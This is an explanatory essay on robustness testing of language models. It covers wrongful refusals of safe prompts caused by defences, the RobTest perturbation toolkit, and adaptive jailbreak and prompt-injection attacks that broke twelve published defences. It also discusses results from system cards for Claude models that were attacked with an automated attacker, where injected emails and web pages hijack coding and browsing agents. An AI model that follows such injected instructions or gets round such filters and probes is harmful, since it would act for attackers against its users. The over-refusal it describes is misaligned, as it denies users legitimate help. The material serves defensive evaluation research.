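A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so it passes any test that counts only harmful answers, however good the judge is and however many attempts the attacker gets. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such a model safe but useless. For classifiers, testers can measure how much a defence reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, as Li and colleagues did in their benchmark, but a general assistant has no single task on which to measure the loss.

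Bayoumi and colleagues used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 similar prompts that are harmful. The harmful prompts are included to catch models that avoid wrongful refusals by answering everything. The layered defence raised wrongful refusals of the safe prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, while refusals of the harmful prompts rose by only 1.5 points on each model. Ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful refusals than this, because most of their prompts don't resemble harmful ones.

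Dividing the drop in attack success by the rise in wrongful refusals gives a rough comparison of the defences. On Qwen, with ten attempts, the self-reminder lowered attack success by 11.7 percentage points for each percentage point it added to wrongful refusals. The figure was 6.3 for spotlighting and 2.9 for the layered defence. The self-reminder's figure is uncertain because it is based on only three additional refusals among 250 prompts. The choice of defence also depends on where it will be used. A bank's help desk might accept the self-reminder's weaker protection to avoid turning customers away, while a service that handles dangerous chemistry might prefer the layered defence.

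Testers also need to keep the defence separate from the judge, the model that scores the test. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have flagged and let through those the judge misses. Rando and colleagues warn that such a defence can score almost perfectly without being effective. Bayoumi and colleagues avoided this by having the defended model check its own answers and a different model score them. The quality of the check then depends on the defended model, which may be why the layered defence worked much better on Llama than on Qwen.

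## RobTest, an evaluation built around the model

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues try to fix several of these faults together with a toolkit called RobTest. It alters a model's test texts in eight ways, meant to widen coverage, increases the amount of each change step by step, and reports how often the model still gives the right answer. It also labels each change by its likely author, offers a choice of access levels and uses two scores, which are all meant to make the test realistic. To deal with invalid texts, RobTest gives less weight to heavily altered ones.

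### Eight kinds of change

Chen and colleagues looked for changes to text that resemble common inputs, that researchers had long studied, and that test different abilities. Their examples all start from the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

| Kind | What it does | Likely author | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats a character | Either | "swet adn playful" |
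| Glyph | Uses characters that look similar | Either | "a ŝmârt, sweet" |
| Phonetic | Changes the spelling but keeps the sound | Either | "I wotch" |
| Synonym | Takes a substitute from WordNet or HowNet | Ordinary user | "sweet and naughty" |
| Contextual | Takes a substitute from a masked language model | Ordinary user | "romantic teleplay" |
| Inflection | Changes the grammatical form of words | Ordinary user | "I watched", "comedies" |
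| Syntax | Rewrites the sentence with a new structure | Ordinary user | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." |
| Distraction | Adds irrelevant text at the end | Attacker | "True is not False." |

Two of these examples already look doubtful, since "naughty" is a poor synonym for "playful" and the syntax example isn't a proper sentence.

Chen and colleagues tag changes by ordinary users as "general" and changes by attackers as "malicious". The three character-level kinds of change have both tags, so RobTest runs each in two versions, which makes 11 tests in all. The tags are a useful reminder that a typo can be accidental or deliberate, but the paper has no data on how often either group writes such texts.

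The tester also chooses how much information from the model the attack can use. RobTest supports rule-based, score-based and gradient-based attacks, but in a pilot test Chen and colleagues saw no advantage in using gradients, and they left gradient-based attacks out of their experiments.

### How much of the text changes

The perturbation degree is the amount of change, and RobTest measures it in three ways:

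- For malicious character changes, it is the share of characters changed.
- For ordinary users' character changes and for all word changes, it is the share of words changed. Each misspelled word gets only one character edit.
- For syntax and distraction, it is 1 − cos(x, x′), where x and x′ are vectors that represent the original and altered sentences.

The same degree can therefore mean very different amounts of change. The example sentence has 51 characters and 9 words. At a degree of 0.3, a malicious typo attack changes about 15 characters, while the ordinary version changes one character in each of about three words. When a model does worse on malicious typos than on ordinary ones, much of the gap may come from the larger number of edits.

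### From many scores to one

RobTest generates at least 100 variants of each text at each degree. It then calculates the average-case and worst-case scores. The published results use seven degrees, from 0.05 to 0.6.

To combine the degrees into a final score, Chen and colleagues use an exponentially weighted moving average. Let θ(1) be the score at the highest degree and θ(n) the score at the lowest. The calculation starts with the most heavily altered texts and works down:

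V(1) = θ(1)

V(t) = βV(t−1) + (1−β)θ(t), for t = 2, …, n.

V(n) is the final score, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. Suppose there are five degrees and the model scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, from the highest degree to the lowest. With β = 0.5, the successive values of V are 0.10, 0.15, 0.275, 0.4875 and 0.694. The table shows how much each score counts for three values of β.

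| Texts | Score | Weight, β = 0.2 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most altered | 0.10 | 0.2% | 6.25% | 41.0% |
| | 0.20 | 0.6% | 6.25% | 10.2% |
| | 0.40 | 3.2% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| | 0.70 | 16.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Least altered | 0.90 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Final score | | 0.846 | 0.694 | 0.405 |

A smaller β therefore puts more weight on lightly altered texts. Chen and colleagues write the opposite, that a smaller β emphasises heavily altered texts and so suits high-stakes uses. Someone who followed that advice for a hate-speech filter might choose β = 0.2 and report 0.846, when emphasising heavily altered texts would have given a score closer to 0.405.

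The published final scores, which use β = 0.5, also depart slightly from the formula. In one test on news stories, the model's average-case score was 94.7 at six of the seven degrees and 94.6 at the other, but its final score was 94.0, which is lower than any average of those numbers could be. The published figures fit a calculation that starts from zero instead of θ(1), which lowers a constant score by a little under 1% over seven degrees. This hardly affects comparisons between models.

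The choice of degrees matters much more. The code page for *RobTest*, from the Tsinghua University group thunlp, lists a default range of 0.1 to 0.6. That leaves out 0.05, which carries half the weight in the published scores. For malicious typos on film reviews, the published worst-case score for the smaller model is 21.4. Dropping the 0.05 level and keeping the others lowers it to 7.3. Users' results are comparable with the published ones only if the degrees match.

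### Results for two models

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa, base and large, on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (short film reviews), AG News and Jigsaw (toxic comments). For each kind of change, they altered every text to seven degrees, with at least 100 variants per degree, which required at least 700,000 altered texts per dataset. The table shows the final scores for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, where its ordinary accuracy was 95.3%.

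| Kind of change | Rule-based, average | Rule-based, worst | Score-based, average | Score-based, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo, malicious | 82.7 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 49.8 |
| Glyph, malicious | 78.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 | 46.6 |
| Phonetic, malicious | 78.4 | 20.9 | 72.8 | 46.4 |
| Typo, ordinary | 92.0 | 53.0 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| Glyph, ordinary | 91.4 | 52.8 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Phonetic, ordinary | 86.8 | 44.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
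| Synonym | 85.3 | 29.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| Contextual | 90.4 | 42.2 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| Inflection | 93.9 | 88.2 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Syntax | 84.4 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Distraction | 92.1 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 48.4 |

Malicious character changes did the most damage and inflection the least. A test that used only inflection would have made the model look almost completely robust. RobTest draws these final scores on a radar chart with one spoke for each kind of change, so that users can quickly see the model's weak points. The full report also shows the score at every degree.

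The lowest worst-case score on AG News was 13.5, for syntax, but that figure may be a mistake. In both the average-case and worst-case rows, six of the seven syntax scores for RoBERTa-base on AG News are identical to those on SST-2, shifted by one degree. At least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

RoBERTa-large did better than RoBERTa-base on all 42 final scores for SST-2. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on simple patterns in the training data, or that the advantage partly reflects higher ordinary accuracy. But the larger model's ordinary accuracy was only 0.6 points higher, while its worst-case score for rule-based synonyms was 8.4 points higher.

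The larger model's lead was less consistent on the other two datasets, where it scored lower on eight of the 84 final scores and tied on one. On Jigsaw, it did slightly worse on three of the four scores for malicious typos. Those gaps were about one point, too small to mean much with 1,000 texts, but they give no reason to expect a larger model to be better at detecting insults that people misspell on purpose.

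### Why random changes gave lower worst-case scores

Score-based attacks, which use more information about the model, did more damage on average, but rule-based attacks usually produced the lower worst-case scores. For example, with malicious typos on SST-2 at a degree of 0.05, RoBERTa-base got 90.1% of the rule-based variants right, but it got every variant right for only 35.5% of the reviews. For score-based variants, the figures were 71.7% and 66.3%.

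Chen and colleagues think this is because score-based attacks change only the few most important words, which limits the search. The variants of one review therefore resemble one another, and the model tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. Rule-based attacks spread their changes over the whole text. Most of those changes don't fool the model, but a hundred varied attempts are more likely to include one that does.

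Distraction is an exception, as the score-based version had the lower worst-case score in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, such as 48.4 against 66.0 for RoBERTa-base on SST-2. Distraction adds text to the end instead of changing existing words, so focusing on important words may not narrow the search in the same way.

Running both kinds of attack and using the lower result gives a more cautious estimate. Some of the published pairs of worst-case and average-case scores also need careful reading. For contextual changes on AG News, RoBERTa-base has a score-based worst-case score of 90.6 but an average-case score of 89.1. If both scores described the same variants, the average could not be lower, because a text that passes the worst-case test also gets full marks in the average.

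### What the annotators accepted

The weighting assumes that lightly altered texts are more likely to be valid. To test this, Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 successful adversarial examples for each kind of change at each of five degrees. The annotators saw the original text, its label and the altered text. An altered text counted as valid if a majority judged that it had kept its label and the meaning behind the label. Earlier human studies had not tested this standard directly. The table shows the share of valid texts.

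| Kind of change | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo, malicious | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Glyph, malicious | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Phonetic, malicious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Typo, ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Glyph, ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phonetic, ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Synonym | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
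| Contextual | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Inflection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Syntax | – | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Distraction | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The design's assumption holds for malicious typos. Almost all are valid when 5% of the characters change and almost none are when 80% do, so discounting the higher degrees makes sense.

For most other kinds of change, the kind predicts validity better than the degree does. Phonetic changes at a degree of 0.8 were 98% valid, while synonyms at 0.05 were only 44% valid. The synonym figure comes from 50 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 58%, still far below 98%. The annotators may also have been lenient, because they could see the label the altered text was supposed to keep.

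Chen and colleagues also compared degree with three common filters: sentence similarity, grammatical errors, and perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. They sorted the altered texts into five levels by each measure and found that human judgements of validity followed degree most closely. This supports degree as a rough guide across all the changes together, but doesn't show that it is a good guide for each kind separately.

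### Where the weighting fails

Weighting by degree doesn't fix the synonym test, because most of the successful examples are invalid even at the most heavily weighted degree. On SST-2, rule-based synonyms at a degree of 0.05 lowered RoBERTa-base's average-case score by 5.1 points, from 95.3 to 90.2. If 44% of the altered texts that fooled the model were valid, only about 2.2 of those points reflect real errors. At a degree of 0.5, the score fell by 20.7 points, but if 14% of those texts were valid, real errors account for only about 2.9. These are rough estimates from small samples, but they suggest that nearly all the additional drop at higher degrees came from texts whose meaning had changed.

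The weighting also counts heavily changed texts too little when the changes stay valid. Inflection is at least 98% valid at every degree, and the annotators accepted every glyph example at every degree, so validity is no reason to discount the higher degrees of either. The discount makes little difference for inflection, which the model handles well, but it makes a large one for ordinary glyph changes. RoBERTa-base's worst-case score under rule-based glyph changes fell from 64.7 at a degree of 0.05 to 3.8 at 0.6, yet its final score was 52.8. Counting all seven degrees equally would give 29.6. A lower weight could still be justified if people rarely write texts in which more than half the words contain an odd character.

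Chen and colleagues suggest a better method, weighting each degree by the annotators' validity scores. For the four degrees that have both a score and a validity figure, this gives 21.1 for malicious typos, close to the published 21.4, and 37.9 for ordinary glyph changes, well below the published 52.8. But these weights still only determine how much each degree counts. For synonyms, a tester would also have to remove the invalid texts from the score at every degree.

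The table also affects the paper's practical advice. Chen and colleagues conclude from the radar chart that RoBERTa-base often fails when users vary their sentence structure, and recommend training it to handle syntax better. But many of the apparent failures may be bad paraphrases, since only 28% of the successful syntax examples were valid at a degree of 0.1 and 6% at 0.3. Their other main recommendation, not to rely on the model for security tasks such as detecting hate speech, has better support. On Jigsaw, malicious typos at a degree of 0.05 cut the worst-case score from 90.9 to 54.6, and the annotators accepted 96% of such typos.

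### Limits and later work

Chen and colleagues call their weighting approximate and less than optimal. They say that more kinds of change are possible, including task-specific ones, and that the experiments were mainly a demonstration. They didn't test any defences, although RobTest can produce altered texts for adversarial training. The framework also leaves out attacks that don't fit one clear kind of change, such as examples people write freely to fool a model.

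Later studies have met some of the same demands, usually by other means. FLUKE comes closest on coverage and validity. Otmakhova and colleagues used 17 kinds of change and controlled the amount of change by discarding texts that had changed more than expected. For classification tasks, four annotators then checked each remaining text. The first check was for fluency and the intended change, and in most tests 70–90% of the texts passed. In the second, annotators chose the label without seeing the original one, which avoids a possible source of leniency in Chen and colleagues' study.

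The two projects rank the most harmful changes differently. In FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues found that fluent changes, such as a new style or sentence structure, generally caused more trouble than corrupted spelling. In RobTest, malicious misspellings did the most damage to RoBERTa on SST-2. FLUKE made small edits, while RobTest could alter more than half the characters in a text. FLUKE also included negation and tested newer models as well as old ones. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but neither ranking applies to every model and test.

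Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, used degree as a filter instead of a weight. They attacked a Tibetan language model in three ways and kept an altered text only if its edit distance was at most a tenth of its length. Three annotators then rated each remaining text from 1 to 5, and only texts that all three rated 4 or 5 entered the test set. Chen and colleagues' table shows that the ratings are necessary, because a limit of 0.1 would remove most of the unreadable typos but let through many bad synonyms. Three versions of a newer model scored between 55.7% and 57.3% on the finished set.

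Two more recent projects extend this approach. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) groups its tests by type of change, with increasing levels of each, much as RobTest does. Besides paraphrases and misspellings, it covers layout, irrelevant information, longer contexts and contradictory instructions, a range that suits today's models better than a list designed for classifiers. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* argues that fixed rules can't find the weaknesses of a particular model. Its system, MaSTer, rewrites a problem repeatedly to find a version that makes the model fail. It checks that each rewrite keeps the original meaning, whereas RobTest only gives less weight to some degrees of change.

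Other evaluations are narrower or keep the older measures. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests 12 models used for content moderation on a single kind of change, disguised Chinese characters. That is a reasonable way to diagnose one weakness, but not a general test of robustness. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy under attack, attack success rate and the share of text replaced, much as studies of classifiers had done for years.

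RobTest also hasn't become a common standard for models of every size. *SALMAN* (2025) states that a unified framework for large and small language models is still lacking. One practical obstacle is that thunlp's code loads each model as a text classifier and requires a label for every test text. Testing a chatbot's free-text answers would require replacing the loading code and adding a way to judge whether each answer is right.

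## Fixed tests and adaptive attackers for chatbot and agent defences

Many people who add a defence to a chatbot or an agent have checked it with a static test, which uses a fixed set of jailbreaks or prompt injections that others wrote before the defence existed. A low attack success rate on such a test shows that the defence stops most of those attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who finds out how it works and looks for a way round it.

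### Why the attacker should go second

In practice, the defender commits to a design and attackers respond to it. An adaptive attack tests a defence in the same order. The tester studies the defence, redesigns the attack to suit it and keeps trying, as Peng and colleagues did when they attacked DARCY.

A little notation shows why a static test can't replace this. For a given harmful request, let s(a) be 1 if attack a gets past the defence and 0 if it doesn't. A static test that tries every attack in a fixed set S measures

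max s(a) over all a in S.

The request is safe only if s(a) is 0 for every attack that anyone could devise. Those attacks include all of S and many more, so the true maximum is at least as high as the measured one. One successful attack in S proves that the defence can fail, but a defence that stops every attack in S may still fail against an attack outside it.

S is also usually easy, because designers often know the public attacks while building a defence and may train it on those attacks or adjust it until the attacks fail.

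Testers also assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, because a defence that depends on a secret design fails as soon as somebody leaks or guesses it. Security engineers have worked this way since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

### An early warning

Researchers proposed many defences for image classifiers, but later work showed that most were flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. Some of these defences had only masked their gradients. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned that chatbot research was about to repeat this pattern.

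For example, they looked for defences against a jailbreak that Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year, and found one, published a month after the jailbreak, that came with a mathematical guarantee. This defence splits a prompt into all its substrings, uses a second model to check whether any of them is harmful, and refuses the prompt if one is. The user's original request is always among the substrings, so the defence should catch harmful requests at least as reliably as the second model does.

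The guarantee assumes that the prompt contains a recognisably harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues dropped that assumption and got a harmful answer with a prompt that the second model did not flag. The guarantee, like SAFER's for listed synonyms, therefore covers only attacks that meet the proof's assumptions. One example doesn't show how often attacks outside those assumptions would work.

Schwinn and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state those rules in full: whether the model has a protective system prompt, which part of the input the attacker can change and by how much, whether images count as well as text, and what the attacker's goal is. They argued that the tighter the rules are, the more likely the defence is to fail when someone loosens them. Robust encodings failed in this way when Charmer could insert spaces.

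They still favoured simple shared benchmarks, which make results easier to compare and leave less room for mistakes. Such benchmarks are compatible with adaptive testing as long as they fix only the harmful requests and let the attacker choose the wording.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Two years later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere found that few designers had taken such advice (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They describe the testing of language-model defences as worse than that of image defences a decade earlier. Most designers reused a fixed set of known attacks. Others ran a general-purpose attack program with a small budget, without adapting it to the defence.

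Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defences and attacked each with whichever of these methods they expected to work best:

- Gradient-based attacks, which use the model's inner workings.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks, gets a score for each and learns to write higher-scoring ones.
- Automated search, a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the changes.
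- People, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

They mostly followed the test procedure that each defence's designers had used. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so a judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the results. The table gives the highest success rate they report for an automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success under adaptive attack |
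|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text in the prompt to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
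| Protect AI Detector | Filters text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

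The papers that introduced most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are the simplest, since they only change the prompt. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

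MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its designers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. Attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. As with BERT, training on known attacks seems to have protected the model mainly against those attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image research, the only kind of adversarial training that gave lasting protection searched for new attacks throughout the training. Even this protected only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

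Three of the four filters are BERT-style classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they closely resemble the models that TextFooler fooled in 2019. The search had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its decision, which makes it a score-based attack. An outsider would often not have the score. But people in the competition produced 123 successful injections against filters even under the strictest setting, so hiding the scores is not enough to protect a filter.

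A stricter filter might not help much either, because many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. A filter that blocked them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word, puts the suspicious text next to that request, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the word. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with an unrelated request in its place. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the material the agent read.

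The MELON results also give a rare measurement of how much it helps to keep a defence secret. Search attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker could use the paper and the code. Secrecy would therefore have stopped some attacks, but not most of them.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared people with automated search on a subset of the scenarios and defences. Search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. However, a case counted for the participants if any one of them solved it, so a typical participant may well have done worse than the search.

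The collective result matters more to a tester, though, because a defence on the internet faces everyone at once. In almost a third of the cases, a tester who relied on search alone would have missed a weakness.

The result is also the opposite of what happened in image research, where a program that needed little compute could break a defence more reliably than any person. Programs that attack chatbots are slower and less dependable, partly because they can't change text in small steps. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try.

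### How far the results go

Each defence in the table faced its own benchmark and its own attack, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. PIGuard's 71% means that it failed most of the time, but doesn't show that it is better than MetaSecAlign, at 96%.

Nasr and colleagues also put no limit on the attacker's effort, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They consider a defence insecure if a group of processors can break it by running for a day. That is a fair standard for a designer who claims that a defence is robust. But a company deciding whether to install a filter needs to know how many of the attacks it actually receives would be blocked by the filter. The phishing emails that Dalmiere and colleagues examined suggest that most attackers use simple tricks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters, though limited, are useful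 because they block unsophisticated attackers.

An adaptive test can also mislead. The attack may fail because the tester ran out of time or ideas, and a later attacker may do better. Nasr and colleagues say that the most a test can show is that someone tried hard to break a defence and failed.

### How laboratories test agents now

In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes the tests run on the model, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It reports prompt-injection results separately for coding, for operating a computer through its screen, and for web browsing. VentureBeat noted in June 2026 that other developers didn't break their results down this way.

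Anthropic's next card, published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, gives more detail about where the attacks come from. The table lists the scenarios in that card, plus the bug bounty, which Anthropic had run for earlier models.

| Test | Who or what attacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions | Results for 1, 10 and 15 |
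| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, a program trained on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 per scenario |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks by professional testers, first made against an older model | 10 per scenario |
| Bug bounty | People attacking the newest model directly | Not stated |

Only the bug bounty is fully adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense. Shade, an attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, learns from its failures, but in the standard coding test it learned on earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against the new ones. Its attacks were therefore well tuned to the scenarios but not to the model under test. In July Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5, and the September card has no bounty results for Fable 5.1.

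### The benchmark that governments helped to build

Gray Swan made its benchmark with several developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from competitions in which members of the public tried to make agents leak private data, delete files or spend money. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on many models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who included people from both government bodies as well as OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, described the first competition.

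On the September version, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against prompt injection, while the other models may have had theirs on, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Claude in that respect.

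The attacks in this benchmark are fixed, so a model's score depends partly on whether they were designed for it. Models used in a competition do worse on the benchmark than other models because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of the comparison. This makes it fairer, but the remaining models are tested only on attacks designed for other models.

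Gray Swan tries to keep the benchmark up to date by running new competitions. Between July and September, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and gained 670 attacks. Opus 5's figure for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The newer attacks are a likely reason for the rise, although Anthropic had also changed the test conditions. Anthropic had already retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models scored at or near the maximum, so the scores could no longer be used to tell the models apart.

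### Three scores for one model

The coding test shows most clearly how much results depend on the attacker. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. In September, it reported 2.68% for the same model on a test with the same design. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose to 90.93%.

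The table shows the September results for models that reason before they answer. The first three columns give the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Probes, an extra safeguard, check what an agent reads and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Older Shade | Newer Shade | Newer Shade, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 | 36 of 40 |
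| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.47 | 15.76 | 35 of 40 |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older Shade, but much less robust than Fable 5.1 against the newer one. Anyone expecting a determined attacker would have chosen the wrong model from the older results. Anthropic doesn't say which models the newer Shade trained against, and any model used in that training would be at a disadvantage.

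Some of these figures also partly reflect the behaviour of a different model. Fable's safeguards against misuse include a classifier that detects sensitive cybersecurity requests and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Coding tasks often trigger it. In the newer test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and all the successful attacks came from those answers. Dividing 56.87 by 64 suggests that Opus 4.8 followed the injected instruction in nearly nine out of ten of the requests it answered.

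Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is a strong result, although the requests that the classifier let through may have differed from those it handed to the older model. The older model probably also explains most of the rise from 0.56% to 2.68% for Opus 5, because the September test was the first to include these handovers. So a safeguard meant to stop the product from helping hackers made it more vulnerable to these attacks. Evaluators need results for both the model and the whole product to see this weakness and how well the newer model did.

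The probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by about 80%, but Shade still broke every scenario at least once in 200 tries. Anthropic doesn't report training Shade against the probes. Nasr and colleagues got past filters by letting the attacker learn from the filter's output, so an attacker that learned from the probes' output might do better than 18%.

Anthropic has published newer Shade results only for coding. In the computer-use test, the older approach had success rates of 0.07% against Fable 5.1 and 0.18% against Opus 5, about as low as the July coding figures for Opus 5. These rates are weak evidence of robustness until a stronger attacker has tried.

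### No successes in the browser

In the browser test, Anthropic's professional testers succeeded in 31.5% of their attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and in 3.70% against Opus 5. With "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. This result led to the most optimistic headline, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article contrasted the result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

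The improvement between models is large, and requiring an attacker to beat two layers separately is a sensible design. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is a weaker result than it looks, because the true share of such scenarios that the same attacks would break could still be about 2%. More importantly, the September version of the test, which has 110 scenarios, reused attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 in auto mode also had no failures there, but for these newer models it was close to a static test, with the same limits as the fixed attacks on which MetaSecAlign had scored 2%.

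Earlier results show how much the setting and the number of attempts can matter. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

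### Testing resistance to jailbreaks

The same gap appears when the user is the attacker. Claude Fable 5 blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, according to SC Media. Anthropic then had a program attack it over 400 turns of conversation, and the program could go back and try something else whenever the model blocked it. The program succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8.

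Here the newer defence resisted an attacker that could respond to refusals much better than the older one did. Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple and it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but it also says that the company has temporarily set the safeguards to block more than it would like while it works on reducing false alarms. On prompt injection, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every reported test, though for coding that is a modest standard, given the newer Shade's results.

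### Whether the attacker is too strong

Anthropic describes its Shade tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated failures may expose the attack. By this argument, the 90.93% figure is a stress-test result and doesn't predict what will happen to users.

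The argument is fair about the percentage, since nobody should expect nine out of ten injected web pages to take over a coding agent. But attackers can still buy access to the same products and practise on their own accounts, where no victim will notice the failures. Those failures matter little if one success then works on many people. Anthropic itself explains in the September card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the instruction in it.

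The attacker's ignorance of how the victim's agent is set up is a better protection, since an attack that works in one environment may fail in another. A test could measure this by training the attacker on some scenarios and trying it on others, with the newest model and all its safeguards in place during both stages. The published Shade results don't separate success on familiar scenarios from success on new ones, because the attacker is trained and tested on the same 40 coding tasks.

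## Whether to study realistic attacks or small well-defined problems

Adaptive attackers, realistic agents and human judges make a test more informative but harder to repeat. For example, Claude Opus 5 did far worse in the coding test after the attacker, Shade, had more training, though nothing else had changed. Fixed tests avoid this problem, but they reveal less about what a determined attacker could do. Researchers disagree about whether to accept results that are hard to compare or to study smaller problems that they can measure exactly.

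### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models isn't making progress. They think its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those researchers studied in simple classifiers.

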